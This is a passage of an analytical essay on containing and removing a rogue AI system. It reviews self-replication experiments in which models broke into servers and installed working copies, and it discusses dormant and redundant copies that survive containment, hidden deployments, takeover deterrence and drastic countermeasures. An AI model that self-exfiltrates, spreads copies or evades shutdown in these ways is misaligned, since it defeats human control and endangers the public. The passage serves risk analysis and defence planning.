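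- **Blocking content.** Defenders identify a pattern in the worm's code and refuse any traffic that contains it. They have two hours, because one description works against every copy.

Those figures assume that the whole internet takes part. Moore and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, where only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, covering 99.7% of the routes between networks. A worm ten times as active as Code Red still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines within a day, however quickly the providers reacted, because it spread through the few routes they did not cover. Against Code Red itself, filtering by the 40 largest providers kept infections below 5%. For a fast-spreading AI system, a few countries or cloud companies that refused to take part could matter more than an hour's delay elsewhere.

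WannaCry is a somewhat more hopeful precedent. In 2017 it encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that worms like WannaCry carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the relevant flaws has so far been enough to interrupt them. Defenders do not have to find every infected machine, because the worm cannot enter a machine that lacks the flaw. But many organisations had not installed the patch for the flaw WannaCry used, although it had been available for months before the outbreak.

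### Larger than a worm, and more adaptable

Large AI models are much harder to copy than worms. In the Palisade tests, the weights of one medium-sized model took up about 119 gigabytes, and each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up on a server with specialised chips. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would fill 50 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 hours.

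Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argue that moving so much data through a monitored company network would look suspicious. One said that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers and unusual chip use are detectable in principle, but note that both are routine at organisations that work with AI. They also cite a 2024 estimate that companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion.

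Air and colleagues think the main limit on how fast copies spread would probably be finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable from the internet and have a flaw the model can exploit. Few servers qualify at present, so a large model would spread far more slowly than its copying time suggests. If copying time were the only limit and copies doubled every hour, one copy would become more than a trillion in under two days, far more than the world's machines could run.

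In another respect, AI systems would be harder to stop than earlier worms. A model can study each machine and work out a different way in, so fixing one flaw does not block its other methods. Its attacks may also share no pattern that defenders could filter out. Moore and colleagues foresaw this problem with worms that change their own code. If every copy looks different, filtering by content works no better than blocking machines one by one. For a worm as fast as Code Red, defenders would then have 20 minutes to react instead of two hours.

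### What models managed in 2026

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines full self-replication as a model setting up its weights and the software that runs them on another machine without human supervision. Earlier tests usually gave the model access to the second machine or measured the steps separately. In a 2025 test, an open model succeeded 70% of the time when it already had access.

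Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026. Each model had to break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy there. The rates below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
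| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Small Qwen models did copy themselves, the best of them in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, that model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after a single instruction and with no further human help.

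That demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. With a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If each copy had only one attempt, the full chain would succeed about one time in a thousand, although real copies could keep trying. The servers were also easy targets, since each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the model which server to attack.

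Developers have since released stronger models than any in the table. GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a hardened test network unaided, which suggests that entering a machine is now a smaller obstacle than it was in May. A system would still have to copy its weights and keep the copy running.

Guan and colleagues studied a longer outbreak, using a worm built around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, and in seven days it spread to an average of 20.4 of them. Infected machines with powerful chips ran the model for those without, so there was no central computer to switch off. The worm also read published warnings about three flaws and exploited them, though they had become public only after the model's training ended.

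This is an average doubling time of about 1.6 days, starting from one machine. Growth was probably faster at first, because a network of 33 machines soon runs short of new targets. But the researchers had deliberately put common flaws in the network and had not designed the worm to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as better evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It notes that defenders could still stop such a worm by dividing up the network, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen credentials and patching flaws. The experiment shows little about how long the copies would have survived once defenders began taking these steps.

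The newest results concern household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic in which a model with nine billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan describes another test, in which the researchers split a Google model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly.

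The researchers also placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like such devices. When it used GLM-5.2, the large open-weight Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in, the worm reached all eight computers in four of five trials. Smaller models could complete many of the steps but not combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimate from past rates of improvement that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that small models able to spread this way may follow soon after.

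Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that this experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the programs with instructions to spread, and the target machines did not require a password. These are good reasons to doubt that a small model could do the same on real devices today. They are weaker objections to the research as a whole, because the models in the other two studies had to break in. Together, the studies cover all the main steps, but none shows a model completing them against defended machines that it had to find itself.

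None of them shows a model spreading without being told to, either. Air and colleagues tested only whether models can replicate, not whether they tend to. They report that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, although some models had tried to copy their weights in experiments designed to provoke this. OpenAI also reported no attempt in July. But a person could tell a model to spread, as the researchers did.

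A rogue copy might also avoid the hardware problem by staying on its developer's computers, as in the hidden deployment that Cotra fears. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, says METR concluded in a report that models can now start small rogue deployments inside the companies that built them.

For now, the copies that would be hardest to remove are also the least capable. Barnett and colleagues think it is technically straightforward to shut down systems that run only in data centres, but that it could be effectively impossible to track down copies on personal computers or hijacked devices. Leading models need scarce hardware, which limits the number of places responders have to search. A small model could hide on millions of devices, but it could do less harm from each.

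Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to spread slowly at first, with a doubling time of days. If the number of devices running it doubled every three days, it would grow from one to a million in about two months. Two months would be long enough to respond, but the spread could go unnoticed because few people monitor devices such as televisions for intrusions.

### Why containment is not recovery

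Even a completely successful quarantine can leave copies behind, and these still have to be eradicated. Gruetzemacher thinks a contained system would probably start running again as people reconnected the machines that held it, even if it had taken no special steps to survive.

Removal is easiest in the self-exfiltration window, before a system has spare computers. The Anthropic experiment with TV boxes can illustrate how quickly that advantage disappears. Suppose a model is split into 15 pieces on 15 boxes, it needs all of them to run, and each box has a 5% chance of being unplugged on a given day. The model would have only a 46% chance of surviving the day. If it kept each piece on two boxes, that chance would rise to 96%. It could then probably outlast casual interruptions, and responders would have to remove both copies of at least one piece to stop it.

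Gruetzemacher's most difficult case is an adversary that prepares for defeat by leaving dormant pieces of itself on many consumer devices before responders act. The pieces start working together again when people relax the restrictions. The revived system might run very slowly, but it would have learned from its first attempt. It would also need access to a great many devices in advance. Getting that access would take long-term planning and considerable skill at hacking or persuasion, and no incident in 2026 came close to this.

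A problem can restart with much less preparation if responders miss a password, an account or a stored file, as with the administrator key that later agents found at OpenAI in July.

It is also hard to know when the last copy has gone, because searches that find nothing are much weaker evidence against dormant copies than against active ones. Suppose responders think there is a 20% chance that an active copy has survived, and each weekly search would have a 50% chance of finding it. After three searches that find nothing, the chance that it has survived falls to 3%. If the copy is dormant and each search has only a 5% chance of finding it, three empty searches reduce the chance only to about 18%.

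Gruetzemacher suggests that restarted systems should run in a "safe mode" with limited functions until investigators have checked them. He also considers a proposal for an AI system that hunts rogue copies. To work, it would probably need as much freedom as the system it was hunting, so people could lose control of it too. Both ideas depend on recognising a copy. If responders cannot do that reliably, they can either replace the hardware or leave some restrictions in place.

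Gruetzemacher thinks replacing computers and network equipment could give almost complete confidence that the threat was gone. This is realistic for a small incident, and Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines in July. On a national scale, it could take years because factories would have to produce the new equipment. Restrictions would have to continue in the meantime, and operators would have to avoid restoring a hidden copy from their backups. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose this option unless the damage was already close to existential.

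People might leave some restrictions in place, for example by restoring electricity but keeping networks disconnected. This could contain a copy indefinitely without anyone having to find it. But the losses from the restrictions would grow every day, while the copy would probably give no sign that it still existed, so people would be strongly tempted to reconnect. If they did so while a copy survived, they would face the original threat again, on top of the losses they had already suffered.

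The better choice would depend on where the copies were. A million infected TV boxes would cost about $55 million to replace at the price in Anthropic's experiment, which is small compared with the estimated damage from Code Red. The difficulty would be identifying the boxes and persuading a million owners to give up devices that still seemed to work. Internet providers could block the boxes they knew about for years, with little effect on anyone else. In a large data centre, the owner is known and can be ordered to replace machines, but each machine costs far more, and other people's services may depend on it.

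## What the most drastic measures would do and cost

If copies of a rogue system are in too many places to find, people could try to disable something every copy needs, such as working electronics, network connections or electricity, but people need these things too. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three such measures. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer says that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" and worries that they rarely consider how well the options would work.

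Vermeer considers only an extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and will probably cause a catastrophe soon. He chose measures that might work everywhere and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. The purpose of setting one off would be to destroy the computers the rogue AI runs on, or the power and communications equipment they depend on.

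One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would be near full strength over only about a tenth of that area. Vermeer estimates that roughly 50 to 100 explosions would cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land.

Even then, many of the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the strength of the pulse inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The electricity grid is probably an easier target, but data centres have backup generators and most homes do not, so the attack could leave millions of people without power while the AI kept running.

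Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. And people would lose computers and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, especially worldwide. If responders know where the AI is running, he would rather they cut power to that data centre or region.

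### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading further and from coordinating with each other. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt one:

- **Stop the routing.** The largest network companies tell other networks how to reach them, and could all withdraw this information at once. Most of the internet would then become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all these companies, and most are probably based abroad.
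- **Stop the directory.** Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of them have headquarters in the United States, so this may be easier to arrange. However, many networks keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
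- **Disconnect the cables.** Responders could cut connections at the buildings where networks meet and at the landing points of undersea cables. There are more than a thousand such buildings and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the busiest would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

Vermeer thinks the first two methods might be feasible for a while, though a clever AI could probably get around them. He considers complete physical disconnection impossible in the time available.

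Gruetzemacher replies that a shutdown can be disruptive without being complete, although he expects copies to continue spreading. If a partial shutdown cut a one-gigabit-per-second connection to a hundredth of its speed, sending a model with five trillion parameters would take about 46 days instead of 11 hours. A nine-gigabyte model would take only two hours at the reduced speed. Slower networks would therefore delay the largest models most, and these are usually the most capable.

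The shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, military operations and the systems that run factories and utilities. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if nobody has prepared for it. Responders would still have to remove the AI from every machine and organise that work without the internet.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release two kinds of specialised AI program against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. Both would need advanced hacking skills, which Vermeer assumes would be available because the rogue AI would already have them.

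The vermin might lose the competition for computing power, and people might struggle to get rid of them afterwards. A built-in off switch would make removal easier, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it first. Even if the vermin worked, they would slow down or disable computers that other people depended on.

It would be hard to build a hunter/killer AI that is both controllable and strong enough to defeat a rogue AI. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks hunter/killer AI is more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but he calls it highly speculative.

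The order of these measures would matter. In Vermeer's example of a combined strategy, responders use the AI programs first, then shut down the internet to limit what remains of the rogue AI, and use the pulse only as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would save the programs mainly for cleaning up after containment, because they do not immediately cut off what the rogue AI depends on. But if containment meant disconnecting networks, the programs could not spread over them either. Responders would have to install the programs machine by machine or reconnect part of the network.

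Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention especially important. He left out local measures, such as dividing up networks and cutting power to data centres, so some responses might still work. He thinks countries that planned together before a crisis could take many such measures quickly, and do less damage than one country would by acting alone on a global scale.

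### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much essential infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Typical measures | Harm expected from the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, shutting down one data centre at most | Local disruption, with little effect on essential infrastructure |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, disrupting networks, disabling robots | Severe economic damage, and possibly a collapse of supply chains if it lasts for days |
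| 2 | Emergency shutdown of power and production over wide areas | Near-certain catastrophe, probably affecting billions of people through disrupted medical care, food and water |

An internet shutdown belongs in Class 1. Gruetzemacher mentions an electromagnetic pulse as one possible way to create Class 2 conditions. The table covers only the harm from the response, so an incident could be very damaging even if Class 0 measures end it. For example, an agent might release harmful software worldwide before its operators stopped it.

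He suggests using each class only once the damage from an incident is about as great as the damage the response would do. This would prevent a drastic response to a small problem. But a system that is spreading quickly may do little harm until it is too late to stop, so officials would need to estimate the harm still to come rather than rely on the damage already done.

Gruetzemacher also expects a sudden jump between Class 0 and Class 1. He thinks a system that has spread beyond one data centre is probably in many, so responders would rarely need to shut down just two or three. If officials closed a single data centre and that wasn't enough, their next step could therefore be to disrupt a whole country. Class 1 measures would work only if the AI depended on equipment that the authorities could reach.

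### What blackouts have cost

Class 2 measures would deliberately cause blackouts, and past accidental blackouts give some idea of the cost. On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada lost 18.9 million hours of work.

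Anderson and Bell (2012) compared the number of deaths in New York City during the blackout with the number expected from the weather, the season and longer trends. They found about 90 extra deaths. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from disease rose by 25%. The city had full power again by the evening of the second day.

The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* suggests that some people may have died because they could not charge medical equipment or use air conditioning on a hot day, and others from the strain of living without lifts or underground trains. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a research review, adds slower ambulances and closed pharmacies as possible causes.

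The Texas grid failure of February 2021 did more damage. Power cuts during extreme cold affected more than 11 million people, according to *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization* (Golding, Kumar and Mertens, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas). It cites early and very uncertain estimates that the storm and the outage together cost the state $80 billion to $130 billion. The number affected may have been higher. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021) cites a survey in which 69% of Texans said they had lost power at some point, which would be about 20 million people.

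The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025, *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*). Hypothermia caused close to two-thirds of them, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). The newspaper also cites an outside estimate from May 2021, when the official count was 151, that the true toll was four or five times higher, or roughly 600 to 750 deaths. The cold would have killed some people even if the power had stayed on, so a shutdown in mild weather might kill fewer people.

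A more recent blackout, in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, happened in mild weather and lasted only about ten hours. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate that about 167 more people than expected died in Spain on that day and the next two, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal. They also found no clear increase in Spain over the full week, perhaps because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway. Still, the estimate suggests that officials could miss most of the deaths from a shutdown if they counted only those with an obvious link to it.

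### Why a global outage would not scale in proportion

New York had about eight million people in 2003, so the blackout's 90 extra deaths were about 11 per million. At the same rate, a worldwide blackout of about a day would kill roughly 90,000 people. This calculation is too simple, and its result would probably be far too low for a longer blackout.

A region without power can usually get help from outside, including repair crews, fuel and generators. Texas's grid is separate from those of other states, so, as Downer and colleagues point out, it could not rely on them for electricity in an emergency. In a global shutdown, no country could rely on others for electricity or supplies.

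Failures also make each other worse. In Texas, power cuts stopped equipment that supplied natural gas, so gas-fired power stations ran short of fuel and the electricity supply fell further. The state's gas production fell by 45% in five days. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that failures in closely linked systems can interact in ways nobody foresees. Jackson expects AI to add more such links.

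Downer and colleagues found evidence of a similar effect on people in a study of 45,439 long-stay residents of Texas nursing homes. In homes that lost both power and water, the weekly death rate after the storm was 0.6 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. They found no clear increase in homes that lost only one. Although the estimate is imprecise, it suggests that staff may be able to cope with one failure but not two. A Class 2 shutdown would probably cause several failures at once.

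On the first day of an outage, hospitals have generator fuel, shops have food and most patients have some medicine left. These stocks run down at the same time, so the tenth day could be much deadlier than the first. Gruetzemacher warns that supply chains could collapse after only days without digital infrastructure.

Calculating the cost of a blackout from the missing electricity alone can be misleading, as the losses in Texas show. Golding and colleagues valued that electricity at $4.3 billion, based on what firms would have produced with it and what households would have paid for it. Estimates of the total loss were roughly 19 to 30 times higher. Part of the difference came from the cold itself, but the calculation also left out burst pipes, contaminated water and other knock-on damage.

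A deliberate shutdown would be less harmful than these accidents in some ways. Officials could warn people, avoid the coldest weather if they had time, and keep some hospitals connected. Many people also live where power cuts are common and are more used to coping with them. But a rogue AI might leave no time for warnings, and every hospital kept connected might also leave a computer running.

An internet shutdown would cause harm through failed payments, deliveries, emergency calls and industrial controls. Refrigerators, heating and home medical devices could keep working, so the cost of a blackout is a poor guide to the cost of a shutdown. Vermeer does not estimate a daily cost. An estimate based only on online businesses' lost sales could be far too low, for the same reason that the price of the missing electricity was a poor measure of the losses in Texas.

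### Reserves that make a shutdown usable

Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for the harm a shutdown would do by building up reserves of food and medicine and strengthening backup power. These preparations would save lives if officials had to order a shutdown, and would make officials more willing to order one in time because it would do less harm. He considers food the easiest place to start, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although no government has acted on their findings.

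A shutdown could also last only as long as the essential reserve that runs out first. If a city had food for three weeks but hospital fuel for only four days, it would need to restore power after four days. The search for dormant copies could take much longer. In New York, only 58% of residents told the NYC Health Department that they had a working flashlight and three days of food and water, compared with 70% of those who lived with someone who relied on electrical medical equipment.

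Backup power would probably save many of the most vulnerable people. After Hurricane Irma hit Florida, deaths within a week were roughly 25% higher among residents of nursing homes that lost power than among residents of homes that kept it, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. Some of the homes that lost power may also have suffered more from the storm in other ways, so generators might not have prevented all the extra deaths.

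Jackson gives governments a reason to pay for this kind of preparation even if they doubt that a rogue AI will ever force a shutdown. He expects damaging AI accidents to become common, and argues that a country that handles them well could gain more from AI over time than one that developed it first. Reserves would also be useful in storms and ordinary blackouts.

### Would reserves deter an AI system?

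Gruetzemacher also argues that reserves could deter an AI system from trying to take control. If shutting down the power or the networks would kill millions, the system might reasonably expect people to hesitate. The threat of a shutdown would be more credible if people could survive one fairly well.

For example, suppose an AI system's attempt to take control has a 60% chance of success if people hold back and a 10% chance if they use their most drastic measures. If the system thinks there is a 10% chance that people will use those measures, it would estimate its overall chance of success at 55%. If reserves led it to think there was a 70% chance that people would use the measures, its estimate would fall to 25%. A system that thought it had a 40% chance of getting what it wanted by cooperating would then have reason not to try.

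The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it. It depends on the system knowing about the reserves, judging correctly how people will behave, and preferring to wait when its chances are poor. Gruetzemacher recognises that a system about to be replaced may take large risks, which is an important exception. Deterrence would also not prevent accidental loss of control, because no system would be weighing its chances.

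It could also change an AI system's method without changing its aim. A system that expected people to cut the power might wait until it had spread more widely, or avoid open conflict by setting up a hidden deployment like the one Cotra fears. If shutdowns did less damage, officials might also fear them less and order more of them in response to false alarms.

### How slowly preparation happens

Ten years before the 2021 disaster, a winter storm caused similar power cuts in Texas, and federal regulators estimated what it would cost to protect gas-fired power plants from the cold. Adjusted for inflation, equipping all 162 of the state's plants would have cost up to $95 million, according to Golding and colleagues. They calculated that it would be worth spending up to $430 million a year to prevent such failures. Yet the state passed no law requiring the work after the first storm.

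Progress was faster after 2021 but still incomplete. *Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable to extreme weather events* (Golding, 2023) found that new rules fixed many of the problems but left some critical gaps. When severe cold returned in December 2022, Texas avoided rolling blackouts, although some power plants and gas facilities failed again. These measures were relatively cheap and the danger was familiar, so governments may find it harder to justify spending on a kind of emergency that has never happened, particularly one in which they would cut off the power themselves.

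*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* raises similar doubts about protecting infrastructure from attack by a superintelligent system. It responds to another RAND paper, which suggested that existing safeguards might be enough, by pointing out that people have already defeated some of them. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached computers that had no connection to the internet. Strengthening everything an AI system could turn into a weapon might take years, and few political leaders currently see the need.

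These objections are stronger against electronic defences than against reserves, because an AI system can look for flaws in a power station's software but cannot hack stored grain. It could still disrupt the trucks, payments and records that people normally use to distribute food. Reserves would therefore need a distribution plan that works without phones or card payments, and Gruetzemacher says it is unknown whether governments have plans that would work for a whole country.

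## Why even an ordinary shutdown becomes expensive

Responders to a rogue AI system would more often switch off one model or one company's service than cut off a country's power, which would rarely be necessary. For now, the smaller shutdown costs far less than a blackout, but its cost rises as people hand more work to AI. Some people expect it to become so high that nobody will pay it, even if the off switch still works.

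### How dependence builds up

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as the view of a single author, makes this argument in full. The title refers to the claim that an AI system would not have to seize power grids, banks or networks, because people would already have put it in charge of them. The argument has five steps:

1. **Companies use AI because it works.** In 2016, for example, Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Gains like this encourage people to connect AI to more of their tools and data.
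2. **They choose the best system they can afford.** The most capable system therefore tends to become the most widely used. If a system ever becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, it will probably be running much of the economy already.
3. **Competition punishes caution.** Suppose two investment firms have equally good AI systems. One has staff check every trade that the AI recommends, while the other follows the advice blindly and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm earns much more.
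4. **Each improvement becomes the new baseline.** A hospital that saves 100 lives a week adopts AI and begins to save 200. Saving 100 used to be acceptable, but going back to it would now mean letting 100 patients die each week whom the hospital could have saved.
5. **People never agree that the danger is real.** Today's systems seem too weak to justify a shutdown. When stronger ones arrive, there will still be reasonable-sounding experts who say that one more step is safe.

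A shutdown therefore keeps getting more expensive, while people may never agree that it is necessary. The author calls "We can just shut it down" a "fabricated option", meaning that a shutdown is physically possible but nobody should expect it to happen.

The second step is weaker than it looks. The author thinks AI makes switching systems cheaper, because it can convert old data and rebuild software. That helps the best system spread, but it also helps customers leave it. As long as several companies sell models of similar ability, users of a withdrawn model can move to a competitor's. The author accepts that the market might stay divided this way, but notes that each major company is trying to build the single best system.

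A dangerous system may also appear before it has many users, as OpenAI's research model did in July. Developers usually test and use their models before selling them, so a new system may already be dangerous while shutting it down would still disrupt few people.

### From costly to impossible

When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting off all electric power nationwide for two minutes in his memory. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost productivity and put lives at risk. President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. MIRI's author points out that the tribute would have been much easier to arrange than an AI shutdown, because nobody had to believe in a disputed threat and no other country had to take part. The author also thinks people are arguably as dependent on AI now as Americans were on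 electricity in 1931.

But the two-minute blackout had no practical benefit, so even a modest drawback was a good reason to reject it. The episode shows that people object to losing power for a gesture, but it is weak evidence of what they would give up to avoid a disaster. The author concedes that a tribute is a weaker motive, but replies that people will act together against a threat only if they all believe in it.

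The argument that debate would paralyse the response is strongest for measures that many governments would have to take together, such as a worldwide internet shutdown, and weakest for switching off one company's model. On 11 September 2001, US aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. About 4,500 did so, and commercial flights did not resume for two days. The order was extremely disruptive, but it did not need a public debate, because one agency had the authority to give it and everyone could see the attacks. An AI emergency might be much less visible. Even so, Anthropic obeyed the US government's June order the same day, although it disputed that its models were dangerous. Officials could act once they were convinced, without having to convince everyone else.

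The hospital example also leaves out how long the shutdown would last. A loss of 100 lives a week comes to about 43 in three days, or 2,600 in six months. An official who would refuse to give up the AI permanently might accept three days without it. Whether a shutdown is too harmful to order therefore depends partly on how quickly responders can find the remaining copies and make it safe to switch the system back on.

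The harm from a shutdown also depends on who bears it. Users lose services, and the developer loses revenue. The developer and its country may fall behind rivals. People whose skills have lapsed have to manage without the AI that replaced those skills. These four harms can grow or shrink separately, so a measure that reduces one may not reduce the others.

### Lost services and lost revenue

The June order is also the best recent example of users losing a service. Anthropic received the order on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Everyone lost access because Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

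The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disrupted users almost as little as shutting down a leading model could, although Anthropic protested that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The models had launched only three days earlier (Stan 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so few customers had had time to rebuild their work around them. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, and most users could go back to what they had been using the week before. The case therefore shows little about what would happen if a model disappeared after two years of use in hospitals and banks.

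The developer's own loss is harder to measure. Anthropic gave no figure for lost revenue in its June statement. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but gives no amount there. A smaller cost that is easier to identify comes from Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The company says this policy has "real costs for us with customers".

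Pausing training initially costs a company much less revenue than withdrawing a product, because customers can keep paying for existing models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% at the start of trading when it announced in November that it had delayed training its next model. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do the company serious financial harm. They might have reacted differently if Anthropic had stopped selling its main product for six weeks.

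A developer's accounts also don't show the full cost of a shutdown. If a payment company's fraud checks fail because a model is offline, the company and its customers bear most of the loss. The people who suffer most from a catastrophe caused by leaving the model online may likewise never have used it. A developer that considers only its own revenue could therefore shut a model down too readily or keep it running too long. The second mistake seems more likely when the model is profitable and the danger is uncertain.

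### Ground lost to rivals

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. According to the statement, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this research. Many of the people who would have to carry out a pause therefore think competition discourages their employers from starting one.

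Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If its rivals carried on at full speed, a company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in a six-week stop and all of it in three months. Unlike lost revenue, a lost lead can cancel the benefit of stopping. If the next company soon builds a similar system and is less careful with it, the stop will have caused a delay without making the world safer.

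The outcome of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, depends on a choice of this kind. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds worrying but inconclusive evidence that its most capable model is working against it. A Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model.

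In one ending, the committee keeps using the model, and AI systems eventually take control and kill nearly everyone. In the other, it restricts the model, confirms that it is misaligned and shuts it down. OpenBrain returns to an older model and loses much of its lead, so the US government brings other American companies' computing power into the project to keep it ahead. The scenario is fiction and cannot show how a real committee would vote, but it illustrates how a developer with a short lead could lose it by stopping to check a suspicion, since the investigation might take longer than two months.

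A company may also persuade itself that it should never be the one to stop. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley supposes there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic develops AI quickly, and a 60% chance if another company does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid if the numbers are right, but the staff of every company can believe that theirs is the careful one, and they cannot all be correct.

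A company that shuts down a system falls less far behind if its rivals have to slow down too. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that during the June shutdown, the government also asked OpenAI to offer its latest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners. Anthropic therefore probably lost less ground than if it alone had faced restrictions.

Between countries, the dispute is over whether others would slow down too. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a pause would gain time and show China that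 the United States was serious about negotiating. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. The United States would give up some of its lead, but it would find out fairly early whether an agreement was possible.

### Skills that people have lost

The hospital in the MIRI essay can go back to saving 100 lives a week only if its staff are still as good as they were before, and evidence from medicine suggests they may not be. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it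 and in 22.4% afterwards.

The study was observational, so another change at the centres, such as in the doctors' workload, might explain part of the fall. If the AI did cause it, the doctors lost some of their skill within months, even though they were still doing many examinations unaided. People who hand over a task completely might lose more.

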